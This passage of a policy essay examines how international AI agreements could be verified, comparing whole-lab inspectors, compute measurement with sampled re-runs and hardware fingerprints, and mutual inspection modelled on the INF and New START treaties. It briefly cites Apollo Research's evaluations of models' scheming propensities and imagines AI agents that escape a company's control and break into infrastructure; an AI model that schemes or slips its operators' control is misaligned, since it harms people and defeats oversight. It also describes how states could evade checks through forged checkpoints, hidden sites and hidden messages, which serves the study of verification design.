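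Apollo Research would give evaluators less discretion than Choussat and Khoja would. The principles it published in September are based on testing a developer's specific claims, as its pilot at OpenAI does. According to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), any developer must be able to make the pilot's four claims with confidence to continue safely. Checking those claims takes deep and persistent access, but an evaluator who may read almost anything to answer four fixed questions has much less room to drift than one who may also choose the questions.

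However, a verifier with fixed questions may still lack the access it needs to answer them. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that in early December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had confined the whole assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief called the complaint a misrepresentation.

### Inspectors in place of technology

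One argument for giving verifiers access in agreements between states is that many of the best technical tools for checking how chips are used don't exist yet. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical access can often substitute for them. For instance, a chip that could prove what it had computed would let a government check a data centre from abroad, but until someone builds one, an inspector in the server hall can do some of the same checks.

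Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, built on this idea in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They explain that remote methods are at an early stage and that a chip's owner could defeat some of them by not updating the chip's software. They also cite an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that chip controls able to withstand secret cheating by a state would take two to five years to develop. In the meantime, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. MIRI's team expects inspections to become less frequent as control over chips becomes finer, as they should if access is a substitute for technology.

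The draft treaty assigns verification to a Coalition Technical Body, which has divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use and controlling research. A Director-General heads it for a four-year term, renewable once, and can create or disband its technical divisions. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the treaty's compute limits or the boundaries of forbidden research, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governments approve it.

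An Executive Council sits above the Technical Body and at first has only two members, the United States and China. The Council appoints the Director-General and can recall him, adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections. Its own initiatives need consensus, and either member can veto a decision of the Technical Body.

Suppose a Chinese company wants to carry out a training run that is large enough to need approval but below the size the treaty bans. It reports the run to the Technical Body in advance and gives the Body's staff supervised access to all the code and data. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China check that the company is using only approved techniques, and either side can withhold its written approval. Once the run has started, the Technical Body may ask for copies of the model and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It also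 shares information about the run with the US and Chinese governments to help each carry out its own verification.

But Beijing can veto the pause if it objects. France has no seat on the Council, so it could not veto a pause at a French company. The Technical Body therefore has the least discretion over the two countries that matter most to the agreement. MIRI's team would probably call this realistic, since they expect neither country to join a treaty that conflicts with its security interests.

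Leklem and Maheshwari, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala, worry more about relying on states to make accusations. They find that states tend not to call for a challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspected violator, and they conclude that "verification cannot depend on a state being willing to accuse". They propose creating a new inspectorate rather than adding AI to the IAEA's duties. The inspectorate would have institutions like those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors, and a monitoring system that borrows from the test-ban treaty's network of 337 facilities.

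Their network would collect data from power grids, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and any telemetry companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when a state asked or the data showed something odd. An unusual pattern of computing would also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another and no council would have to approve the visit.

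An automatic trigger moves the discretion to whoever sets it. Suppose the network checks 1,000 innocent sites every month and wrongly flags 1% of them. Inspectors would then make 120 pointless visits a year, each giving the host a grievance. A less sensitive trigger would reduce these visits but miss more cheating. The official who adjusts the setting is therefore making a political decision, even if it looks technical. Leklem and Maheshwari list calibrating these triggers among the work still to do.

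### Discretion to expand

A verifier who can pursue anything suspicious can also expand her own job. When the Counting Office drifted from counting chips to judging research, it at least had to ask for each new kind of record. A whole-lab inspector could go just as far without asking anyone, because she could already read the research plans. She might also come across a military contract or an internal quarrel that is unrelated to the agreement but would greatly interest her government.

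Choussat and Khoja don't respond to this objection. Read-only access stops an inspector from interfering with a training run, but it doesn't limit what she investigates or reports.

The draft superintelligence treaty addresses this problem more fully. Its veto, its thirty-day limit on emergency changes and the Council's power to recall the Director-General all restrain the Technical Body. Its commentary suggests limiting governments' new domestic powers through narrowly defined authority, multilateral controls and transparency. But the treaty also lets the Technical Body "elaborate" and modify the list of dangerous AI activities, so some expansion is part of the design. MIRI's team wants this because researchers might find a way to superintelligence that today's rules don't cover.

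The veto is a crude safeguard because a government could use it to block an inspectorate that had found evidence of a violation as easily as one that had overreached. It also works only on decisions. Beijing can cancel a pause, but the American inspector who recommended it will still know what she read beforehand.

### Inspectors from a rival state

A Chinese inspector based in San Francisco would be well placed to help Chinese intelligence, and an American inspector in Shenzhen could help American intelligence. The risk has a precedent in the 1990s, when American intelligence exploited the United Nations inspections in Iraq.

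Choussat and Khoja reply that the loss would differ little from what already happens. Employees of AI companies constantly change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on the company's Slack. A state can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks or hide spyware in hardware before delivery. So if a country tried to race ahead, its rival would soon have its methods anyway.

They may well be right about general ideas, which spread quickly. But spies usually get fragments and risk arrest for them, whereas an inspector would legally get the complete, current record every working day. Anthropic doesn't seem to think its secrets are already lost, since it won't show its model architecture even to METR. That refusal isn't decisive, because companies fear competitors as well as foreign states, but it counts against the claim that little would change.

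A greater danger is what inspectors would learn about a company's defences. Choussat and Khoja suggest that if either country refused or revoked access, the other could still slow it down by sabotaging key suppliers, poisoning its training data or attacking its chips. A year spent reading the target's logs would make such attacks much easier to plan. Choussat and Khoja don't discuss this risk, although it gives both governments a strong reason to refuse the inspectors in the first place.

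The MIRI draft offers more protection. The Technical Body's staff would see training data only under supervision, their access would be logged, and inspectors couldn't take data or storage devices out of the building. These rules would prevent someone from copying a model, but an expert could still remember a good idea and use it at home. MIRI's team admits that verification risks leaking sensitive information and that the agreement would give up America's lead in AI, but they argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse. A government that shared their fear might be persuaded, but for a more modest agreement, such as a temporary limit on post-training, the drawbacks seem too great.

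Apollo Research suggests a neater way to protect company secrets, in which an independent third party reviews the sensitive material and reports only the conclusion. This works only if the company trusts the reviewer with its secrets and everyone else trusts the reviewer's word. METR or Apollo might earn both kinds of trust inside the United States. An inspector sent by a rival government would satisfy only that government. The international civil servants that the Uppsala proposal would employ might do better, but each would still have a nationality and a career to return to.

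### Too few experts

Judging whether a training run breaks a ban on autonomous research requires people who could do such research themselves, and industry pays them far more than international inspectorates pay their staff. Leklem and Maheshwari put the salaries of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years' service, which Leklem and Maheshwari blame for a brain drain. They warn that a future AI inspectorate should learn from that rule, but they defer the question of how to staff it.

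The cost shouldn't stop two governments. A hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, less than METR recently raised in commitments in six months. It would be harder to get member states to approve salaries several times those of their own senior officials. Without such salaries, many inspectors would expect their next job to be at a company they now inspect, which would make it harder for them to accuse that company of anything.

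Finding out whether a model is scheming takes different skills from building one, so Apollo Research argues that an outside group can pool these skills and apply them at several developers. It acknowledges that this works only if outside assessment becomes normal across the industry.

Choussat and Khoja would have AI agents do much of the reading, searching a company's records and flagging possible violations for a human to review. Some help of this kind seems necessary, because no team of inspectors could read every message in a large company. But the agents would include the company's own, and a company that wanted to hide a training run would have a strong reason to tamper with them. Outside agents would avoid that problem but could still be poor investigators, as the outsiders who looked into the Hugging Face attack found. The United States and China would also have to agree on whose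 agents could read the files.

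## The view that AI verifiers should measure only agreed technical facts

A verifier who can read everything in an AI company can misuse what she reads, so some researchers would let her learn much less. In their designs, two parties agree to limit a quantity, such as the total compute of each training run, and the verifier reports only whether one party has stayed within the limit.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so a verifier that reported on one site every week for a year would send out 52 bits, about as much as six letters of text. A large model fills many gigabytes, so nobody could steal one through such answers. The verifier also has little discretion to abuse. The Counting Office drifted into giving opinions on research because its inspectors could keep asking for more records, but a body that only compares two numbers has no reason to do so. The UN Scientific Advisory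 Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds the political advantage that checks built into hardware suit rivals who can't find an outsider they all trust.

Short answers protect secrets only if the parties also agree on the questions. A verifier that chose its own questions could use 40 yes-or-no answers to pick out one possibility from a trillion, which might be enough to work out a secret setting in A's training method.

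### From the factory to the finished model

Designs of this kind usually measure compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that a verifier can count, and few companies make them or own them in large numbers.

According to the Board, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. A verifier could register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* describes such tracking as sufficient for new chips today, because in the worst case governments could halt production at the few factories that exist. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) would follow only random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction, and might exempt people who own only a few.

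The verifier then confirms that the chips are at their registered locations. Inspectors can read serial numbers, and tamper-evident cameras can show whether anyone has moved a rack between visits. A chip could also answer timed signals from a server at a known place. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. But a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. The Board points out that developers can rent data centres in other countries to get around checks on location or shipments.

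Next, the verifier needs a record of what the chips did, but A won't hand over its model or training data. A can instead give B a hash of each file, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents. This commits A to one version of the file without revealing it. B can't reconstruct the file from the hash, but if A later presents the file for checking with even one character changed, its hash won't match the one B holds.

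Finally, the verifier tests whether the record is true by re-running part of the work. A's developer saves checkpoints during training. Using a trusted cluster of chips, the verifier can start from one checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The match is only approximate, because the same calculation can give slightly different results each time. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might also forge checkpoints, so the verifier needs further tests to detect this.

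Re-running shows that the declared work is real, but not that A declared all of its work. If A's site of 100,000 chips ran for 90 days at 40% of full speed, it would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. If A declared only 2 × 10²⁶, more than a third of that total would be unaccounted for. The chips may have stood idle for part of the time, which power meters could confirm.

### How many checks are enough

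Re-running all of the training would take as much computation as the original run, so the verifier checks a random sample of segments. If a share *p* of the segments is false, each check has a probability of 1 − *p* of missing the false ones, so the chance of catching at least one in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For example, A's developer might divide a training run into 100,000 segments and fake 1,000 of them. If the verifier checks 300 segments at random, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one fake.

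| Share of segments that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 27% |

The total number of segments doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks work about as well on ten million segments as on 100,000. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) relies on this for its design and gives the 3,200-check figure for misreporting of 0.1%.

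Rare fakes are much harder to find. About 97% of the time, 3,200 checks would miss a single false segment among 100,000. This hardly matters for a cap on total compute, because one segment can hide very little work, but it would matter for a ban on training with certain data, since a file on nerve agents could fit in one segment. Baker and colleagues accept this limit and aim to verify a rule that covers, say, 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it.

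These figures depend on three assumptions:

- The verifier picks the segments at random after A has handed over its fingerprints. If A could predict the choice, it would fake only the segments that nobody was going to check.
- The checks are independent, which is close to true when the sample is a small part of the total.
- A fake always fails its check. If forgeries passed half the time, 300 checks would catch the 1% fraud only 78% of the time.

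### A data centre that neither side controls

In July 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a scheme that combines these steps. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small data centres, better algorithms quickly raise what a given amount of compute can do, and the agreement may have to cover secret work by armies and intelligence agencies.

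Under the scheme, A installs narrow-purpose verification hardware in its own data centres that produces fingerprints of what the chips do. A and B also build a separate data centre, preferably in a neutral country, where both inspect the machines and control access. A sends its data there in encrypted form, and B sends its tests, some of which it may keep secret so that A can't prepare for them. A program that both sides have read checks A's data against the fingerprints, applies the tests and reports the result. Both governments might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the machines if somebody attacked the building.

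The fingerprints could come from confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that hides a computation from the machine's owner and certifies which program ran. They could also come from separate devices on the network cables. Using both would give two independent records, and a cheat would have to falsify both in a way that matched.

Harack and colleagues think the separate devices might take as little as several months to design and install. New functions inside AI chips would take several years, because the new chips would have to replace the old ones. The researchers consider rules on data-centre computing largely unverifiable today but expect a few years of serious effort to change that.

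They also rule out several kinds of verification. Nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would suit the task almost perfectly but need far too much computing power at this scale. Recording every exchange between the chips in a data centre is also impractical, so the devices would monitor the traffic in and out of larger groups of chips. Detailed rules for AI in weapons are extremely hard to verify because armies guard the relevant information closely and the weapons move around.

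The neutral data centre is the weakest part of the plan. It would hold both sides' secrets, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that no civilian AI data centre is believed to be safe from a state with capable hackers. They call the neutral data centre's feasibility a major crux for the future of AI verification.

A and B could avoid this problem with a blunter rule that limits how many chips an owner can connect at high speed, making it slow and expensive to train a very large model. An inspector could check the cables without learning anything about the models. However, this rule would slow down a lot of harmless work, and Harack and colleagues doubt it could amount to a true ban. The precise limit that A and B want, 10²⁷ FLOP per model, requires the verifier's equipment to handle much more sensitive information.

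### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues start from the ways a state could cheat. Their working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, had not been peer reviewed, but they tested its findings in interviews with 18 experts. For one state to trust another, it has to confirm four claims: that the other state's declared work is real, that this work obeys the rules, that its known data centres did nothing else, and that it has no hidden data centres.

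A cheat will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake. If B would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, A will build a hidden data centre, and B's overall chance of catching A will be about 20%. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle test all four claims.

| Layer | What it can catch | Main weakness | Readiness |
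|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | False or missing records of what a chip ran | Suppliers that one side distrusts; design flaws that are hard to repair after manufacture | Some features exist, but a state could probably get around them |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips | Needs research and manufacture |
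| Analogue sensors, with re-running | Undeclared work and invented results | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error | Needs research, but could fit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | A small and loyal team of cheats | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in a cover story | Staff who lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Other countries can't easily check the evidence | Already exists |

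The sensors and taps help where the chips' own security is poor. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, whereas some external devices could be installed in existing data centres. The layers based on people also protect the technical ones. If A wanted to alter a chip's design to deceive B, it would need help from designers and factory staff, any of whom might reveal the plan. Hundreds of people work on a leading model. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

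Several weak layers of verification can add up to a strong one if they fail for unrelated reasons. If three such layers each miss a violation 30% of the time, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. But layers often fail for related reasons. For example, a secret service that coaches staff for their interviews will also be watching for whistleblowers, so interviews and whistleblowing can fail together.

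A verifier that only measures would be limited to the technical layers, which Baker and colleagues conclude a state could probably get around until research makes substantial progress. The layers that could start soon rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spying. Limiting interviews to a narrow, agreed scope, as they suggest, would help, but an interviewer would still have to judge whether someone is lying.

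### Trusting the meter

Experts disagree widely about whether hardware can be safe from both tampering by A and spying by B. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has reported estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

Some evidence supports the pessimists. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security device with a laptop in 2020. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chips, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

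One reply is to keep the measuring devices simple and separate from the AI chips. The two sides could make them together in older factories, scan them and take random samples apart. Cankaya and colleagues go further with a design that needs no processor trusted by both sides. Their device would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and calculate a fingerprint of all passing data. Optical splitters, which have no electronics, would send A a copy of the light that carries the fingerprints to B, so A could confirm that B received the right fingerprints and nothing else. The device would also use random numbers that A and B generate jointly to rewrite the parts of each data packet in which A could hide a message.

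This clever scheme is still only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It would stop A from sending the results of a secret job out by cable, but not from running the job. B would also need a secure facility with powerful chips to check the data behind the fingerprints, so the problem of trusting hardware would arise again there.

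Other researchers are studying what a verifier can learn from electricity use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a state that claims to be running inference, in which finished models answer users, but is secretly training a model. Training repeats similar steps, so in the paper's model the data centre's power draw has a regular pulse that inference lacks. The paper looks for this pulse with a meter that takes 20 readings a second. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current supplied to a single NVIDIA H200 chip. Results from one chip may not carry over to a site with 100,000, where a state could also try to disguise the pulse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) fairly describes the field as "technically feasible in principle but unevenly mature in practice".

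Even a verifier that only measures power use needs a carefully worded mandate. Harack and colleagues warn that a spy could use power readings taken 1,000 times a second to extract data from a chip, while combined readings from many chips don't pose the same danger. If one party asked for more frequent readings to settle a doubt, the request would sound technical, but granting it could let the verifier extract that data.

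Some equipment could also be used to punish. Under several proposals, chips would stop working unless they received regular licences. If B controlled the licences, it could shut down A's industry during an unrelated quarrel. Baker and colleagues suggest that A could issue the licences itself while B watched without a veto. That would work as long as B did not later gain a veto.

### Sites outside the count

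Sampling can't find a false segment in an undeclared data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that verification fails first at hidden sites. It reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but perhaps a million chips would remain untraced.

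Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four of the smaller ones. A hundred chips fit in an ordinary-looking 12-metre container. *How to Catch a GPU* can't rule out that a state actively trying to hide a site could conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

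How much this matters depends on the cap. At 40% of full speed, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach A and B's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, and one with 100,000 chips would need about nine and a half months. B could probably accept the risk from the smaller site. But the draft superintelligence treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which the smaller site could reach in three days. Better algorithms may make a lower cap necessary, and enforcing it would require a much better search for hidden sites.

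Defenders of compute monitoring reply that the search gets easier once chip tracking has begun. New chips can no longer reach hidden sites, so B only has to look for old ones, which fall further behind each year. This is a good answer for a long agreement, but B would take the greatest risk at the start, when it has the least reason to trust A. During that period, B would depend mainly on satellites, informants and spies, which a measuring body would not control.

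### What to do about an alarm

Even a perfect measurement doesn't show what caused an unusual result. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed its re-run because of hardware noise, an honest site that faced 300 checks would have a 26% chance of failing at least one. After a failure, somebody would have to decide whether the site had cheated.

A and B could settle this in advance by agreeing to ignore one or two failures. False alarms at an honest site would fall below 1%, but the verifier's chance of catching the developer who faked 1% of its segments would also fall, from 95% to about 64%. More checks would improve both figures but cost more. This threshold is a political choice, like the sensitivity of the Uppsala proposal's automatic trigger, but the governments can make it openly before anyone is accused, and an inspector can't change it during an inspection.

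A fixed threshold defines when there is cause for concern, but not how to respond. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe options: ask for clarification, investigate a specific point, demand a more intrusive check, demand a temporary pause, or impose a partial penalty. Each involves judgement, and inspectors carrying out an intrusive check may be reading the same files as a whole-lab inspector.

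Harack and colleagues would tightly limit human judgement. Assessors would enter the neutral data centre only when the automatic tests couldn't settle a question. They would see only the material that the inspected party had agreed to show them, and would send out one bit of information for each judgement. The researchers mention flags visible from far outside the building as a way to send it.

This is a fair reply to the objection that discretion comes back, because it does so only occasionally, on a stated question and with a record of who used it. The assessors would still remember what they had read, so Harack and colleagues suggest banning them from working for any state or major AI company for some years afterwards. In extreme cases, the assessors might have to live in isolation for years, which the researchers consider unworkable in most situations.

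## The view that parties should check each other or themselves

Even a verifier that only compares two numbers needs equipment, staff and perhaps a building that both rivals trust. The alternative is to have no standing third party. Two states can inspect each other, or a government can let its companies check themselves. Neither arrangement creates an international organisation that could later expand its own mandate.

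Who inspects and how much they may see are separate choices. Choussat and Khoja's whole-lab inspectors would work for the two parties and read almost everything. The inspectors whom the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged in 1988 also worked for the parties, but they had much narrower rights.

### Two factory gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. They had finished by 1 June 1991, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. Each side also had to know that the other wasn't building new ones. This was difficult to verify at Votkinsk, a Soviet factory that had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on assembling the SS-25, a permitted longer-range missile with a similar first stage.

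Each side could station up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's plants. The first teams arrived on 2 July 1988, with 24 Americans at Votkinsk and 22 Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for American missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the inspectors could patrol the perimeter, install and run monitoring equipment, watch the exits around the clock and inspect railcars as they left. They had no right to roam the factory itself. The federation's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* explains that the inspectors wrote each report in two originals, one for each government. No original went to a secretariat.

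Other teams visited declared missile sites at short notice. Each side could make 20 such visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Both kinds of inspection stopped at the end of May 2001, after thirteen years.

The arrangement restrained both sides, because a side that made work difficult for the other's inspectors could expect the same for its own. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating the Soviet team in Utah, so the American commander and his deputy frequently flew to Magna to see for themselves.

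Reciprocity also discourages parties from enlarging a mandate. Suppose A and B abolish the Counting Office and post their own people at the gates of each other's data centres to count the chips going in and out. If B's inspectors want to read A's computer logs, B's government has to ask for the right, and A will demand to read B's logs in return. The Counting Office faced no such demand when it asked for more records, because it had no logs of its own to expose.

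Mutual inspectors don't always go home when their original job ends. The Russians left Magna in 2001, but a US team stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009 under START, a later treaty on long-range weapons that expired that month. Russia had a similar right under START and hadn't used it, as the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) notes. The Pentagon's On-Site Inspection Agency, founded in 1988 for the INF Treaty, also survived and soon took on work under several other agreements. But Moscow had to agree by treaty to any new rights the agency gained inside Russia, so mutual inspection did prevent the kind of drift that matters most to the inspected side.

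### How mutual inspection stops

The same reciprocity makes the arrangement easy to break. New START, which took effect in 2011, capped the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The two countries had carried out a total of 328 inspections when they paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

The visits never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, arguing that Western sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling and so gave the United States an unfair advantage. That November it called off a meeting of the treaty's private commission. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States then stopped sending Russia most of its own data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. The treaty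 expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after the last inspection.

Russia withheld access that the United States valued out of anger about a war, not because of a dispute over what an inspector had found. States also expel international inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002, but that normally ends verification in only one country. When mutual inspection breaks down, both sides lose access, because neither will admit the other's inspectors while its own are shut out. Each then has to rely on national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and intelligence.

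Mutual inspection is also weak because a rival can dismiss the findings as propaganda. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it and accused the United States of its own violations, including missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia thought could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia put the disputed missile on display for foreign officers, but the Americans stayed away, and a static display can't show a missile's range. The United States left the treaty that August.

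Inspectors could not help because their mandate had run out thirteen years before the accusation, although the treaty itself had no end date. A neutral body might have produced a finding that other countries believed, but it would still have needed evidence, most of which was American intelligence that Washington was reluctant to show. The resident inspectors might not have caught the missile even if their mandate had continued, since they had watched a different factory.

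### Companies that police themselves

Inside the United States, the Trump administration has mostly argued against outside control of AI companies on the grounds of competition. Trump has been adamant that regulation would inhibit American innovation and help China lead, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He has also declared that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which he believes would destroy the technology's potential, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI.)

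The administration has promoted this approach abroad too. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) describes an American proposal to ask US and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. At a G20 meeting that month, China signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed agreement that discourages rules made specifically for AI.

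Companies give reasons of their own. When Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainty, went beyond the AI Act and would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe. Companies also worry about exposing their secrets, as the negotiations with METR showed. Their own engineers know the systems best and can stop a training run within minutes, which no outside evaluator has the power to do. But the industry isn't united, since Anthropic and OpenAI both invited outsiders in.

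These arguments are stronger against heavy rules than against verifiers. Six evaluators reading logs would hardly slow Anthropic enough for a Chinese company to overtake it. If the administration believes that the companies will keep their promises in the White House Accord, it loses little by letting someone check. A more serious concern is that a verifier's findings would lead people to demand stricter rules. That may well happen, but the findings would presumably have given them a reason to want stricter rules.

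The US government probably could not check for itself either. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The main federal body for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year. Its British counterpart has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

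China has the opposite problem. Its government has ample authority over technology companies and has sent officials to AI laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. But oversight is split among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill, and many of the best experts work at private institutes with no power to demand access. Lee and Hedlin see a framework by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia as a possible template. Under it, developers may fully release "green zone" models, must release "yellow zone" models in stages or under restrictions, and must hold back "red zone" models until a review. But if a company sorts its own models into zones, it also decides which ones need a review.

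Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight between governments and AI laboratories, which is narrower than self-policing, while preparing for a later international inspectorate. They found that inspectors sent by one party to check another tend to examine particular items in depth, whereas institutional bodies get access to broader areas. A government official checking one laboratory's declared training runs would fit the first pattern and could start without a new treaty.

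This is a sensible first step, but it lacks the restraint that worked at Votkinsk, because a company can't send inspectors to the government in return. Only the law and the courts would stop officials from asking for more. The official might also be too lenient, because she would work for a government that wants the company to beat its Chinese rivals. The Chinese government would have little reason to accept her word that an American company had stayed within a limit, and the US government would have just as little reason to accept a Chinese official's word about a Chinese company.

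### A channel without a verifier

In September 2026 the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House announcement gave no date for the channel to open and, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other.

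On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning to "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Exchanging testing methods is useful, but it doesn't let either side see whether the other has used them.

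Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a two-day summit of Pacific Rim economies. The meeting produced three statements about AI, and they don't amount to the same thing:

- In the Chinese account, given in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control.
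- Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.
- Trump announced, also on 20 November, that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". He gave no details.

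TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding, which operations count as major, or how much human participation is enough. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets two seconds after it appears has been involved, but may not have made a real decision. To find out, an inspector would need the command system's logs, which neither army is likely to show the other. The understanding may still have some value, because neither government wants to lose control of its own forces.

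The incident channel would have a more practical use. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines AI agents breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and asks how one government could assure the other that the attack wasn't deliberate. With a channel, Washington could at least tell Beijing within the hour that an American company had lost control of its agents. But a government planning an attack would say the same. Beijing could check the claim only against its own intelligence, unless it received the company's records and believed them. Lee and Hedlin warn that AI companies in both countries don't yet supply the information the channel would need.

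How well parties can check each other also depends on whom each side assigns to respond. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at a May 2024 meeting on AI in Geneva, where the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. A diplomat who receives a log file may not know how to interpret it.

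Mutual inspection would supply better evidence, but Trump has all but ruled it out. After the September summit he put the American lead at a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The lead is a real difficulty for mutual inspection of AI. At Votkinsk and Magna, two established missile powers gave up comparable secrets, but if one side leads in AI, equal rights of access would let the other side learn more. Counting only chips at the gate would reduce this problem, because a count reveals nothing about how to build a model.

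Even if both sides agreed to such a count, a dispute between them might end it. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. If American inspectors had been working at Chinese data centres, Beijing could have sent them home in response, much as Moscow kept American inspectors out over sanctions.

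### Countries and people outside the arrangement

Mutual inspection serves the two parties. During the Cold War, the five Western European countries that hosted American intermediate-range missiles had to admit Soviet inspectors to bases on their soil but had no right to inspect Soviet bases. They could rely on their ally, the United States, to protect their interests.

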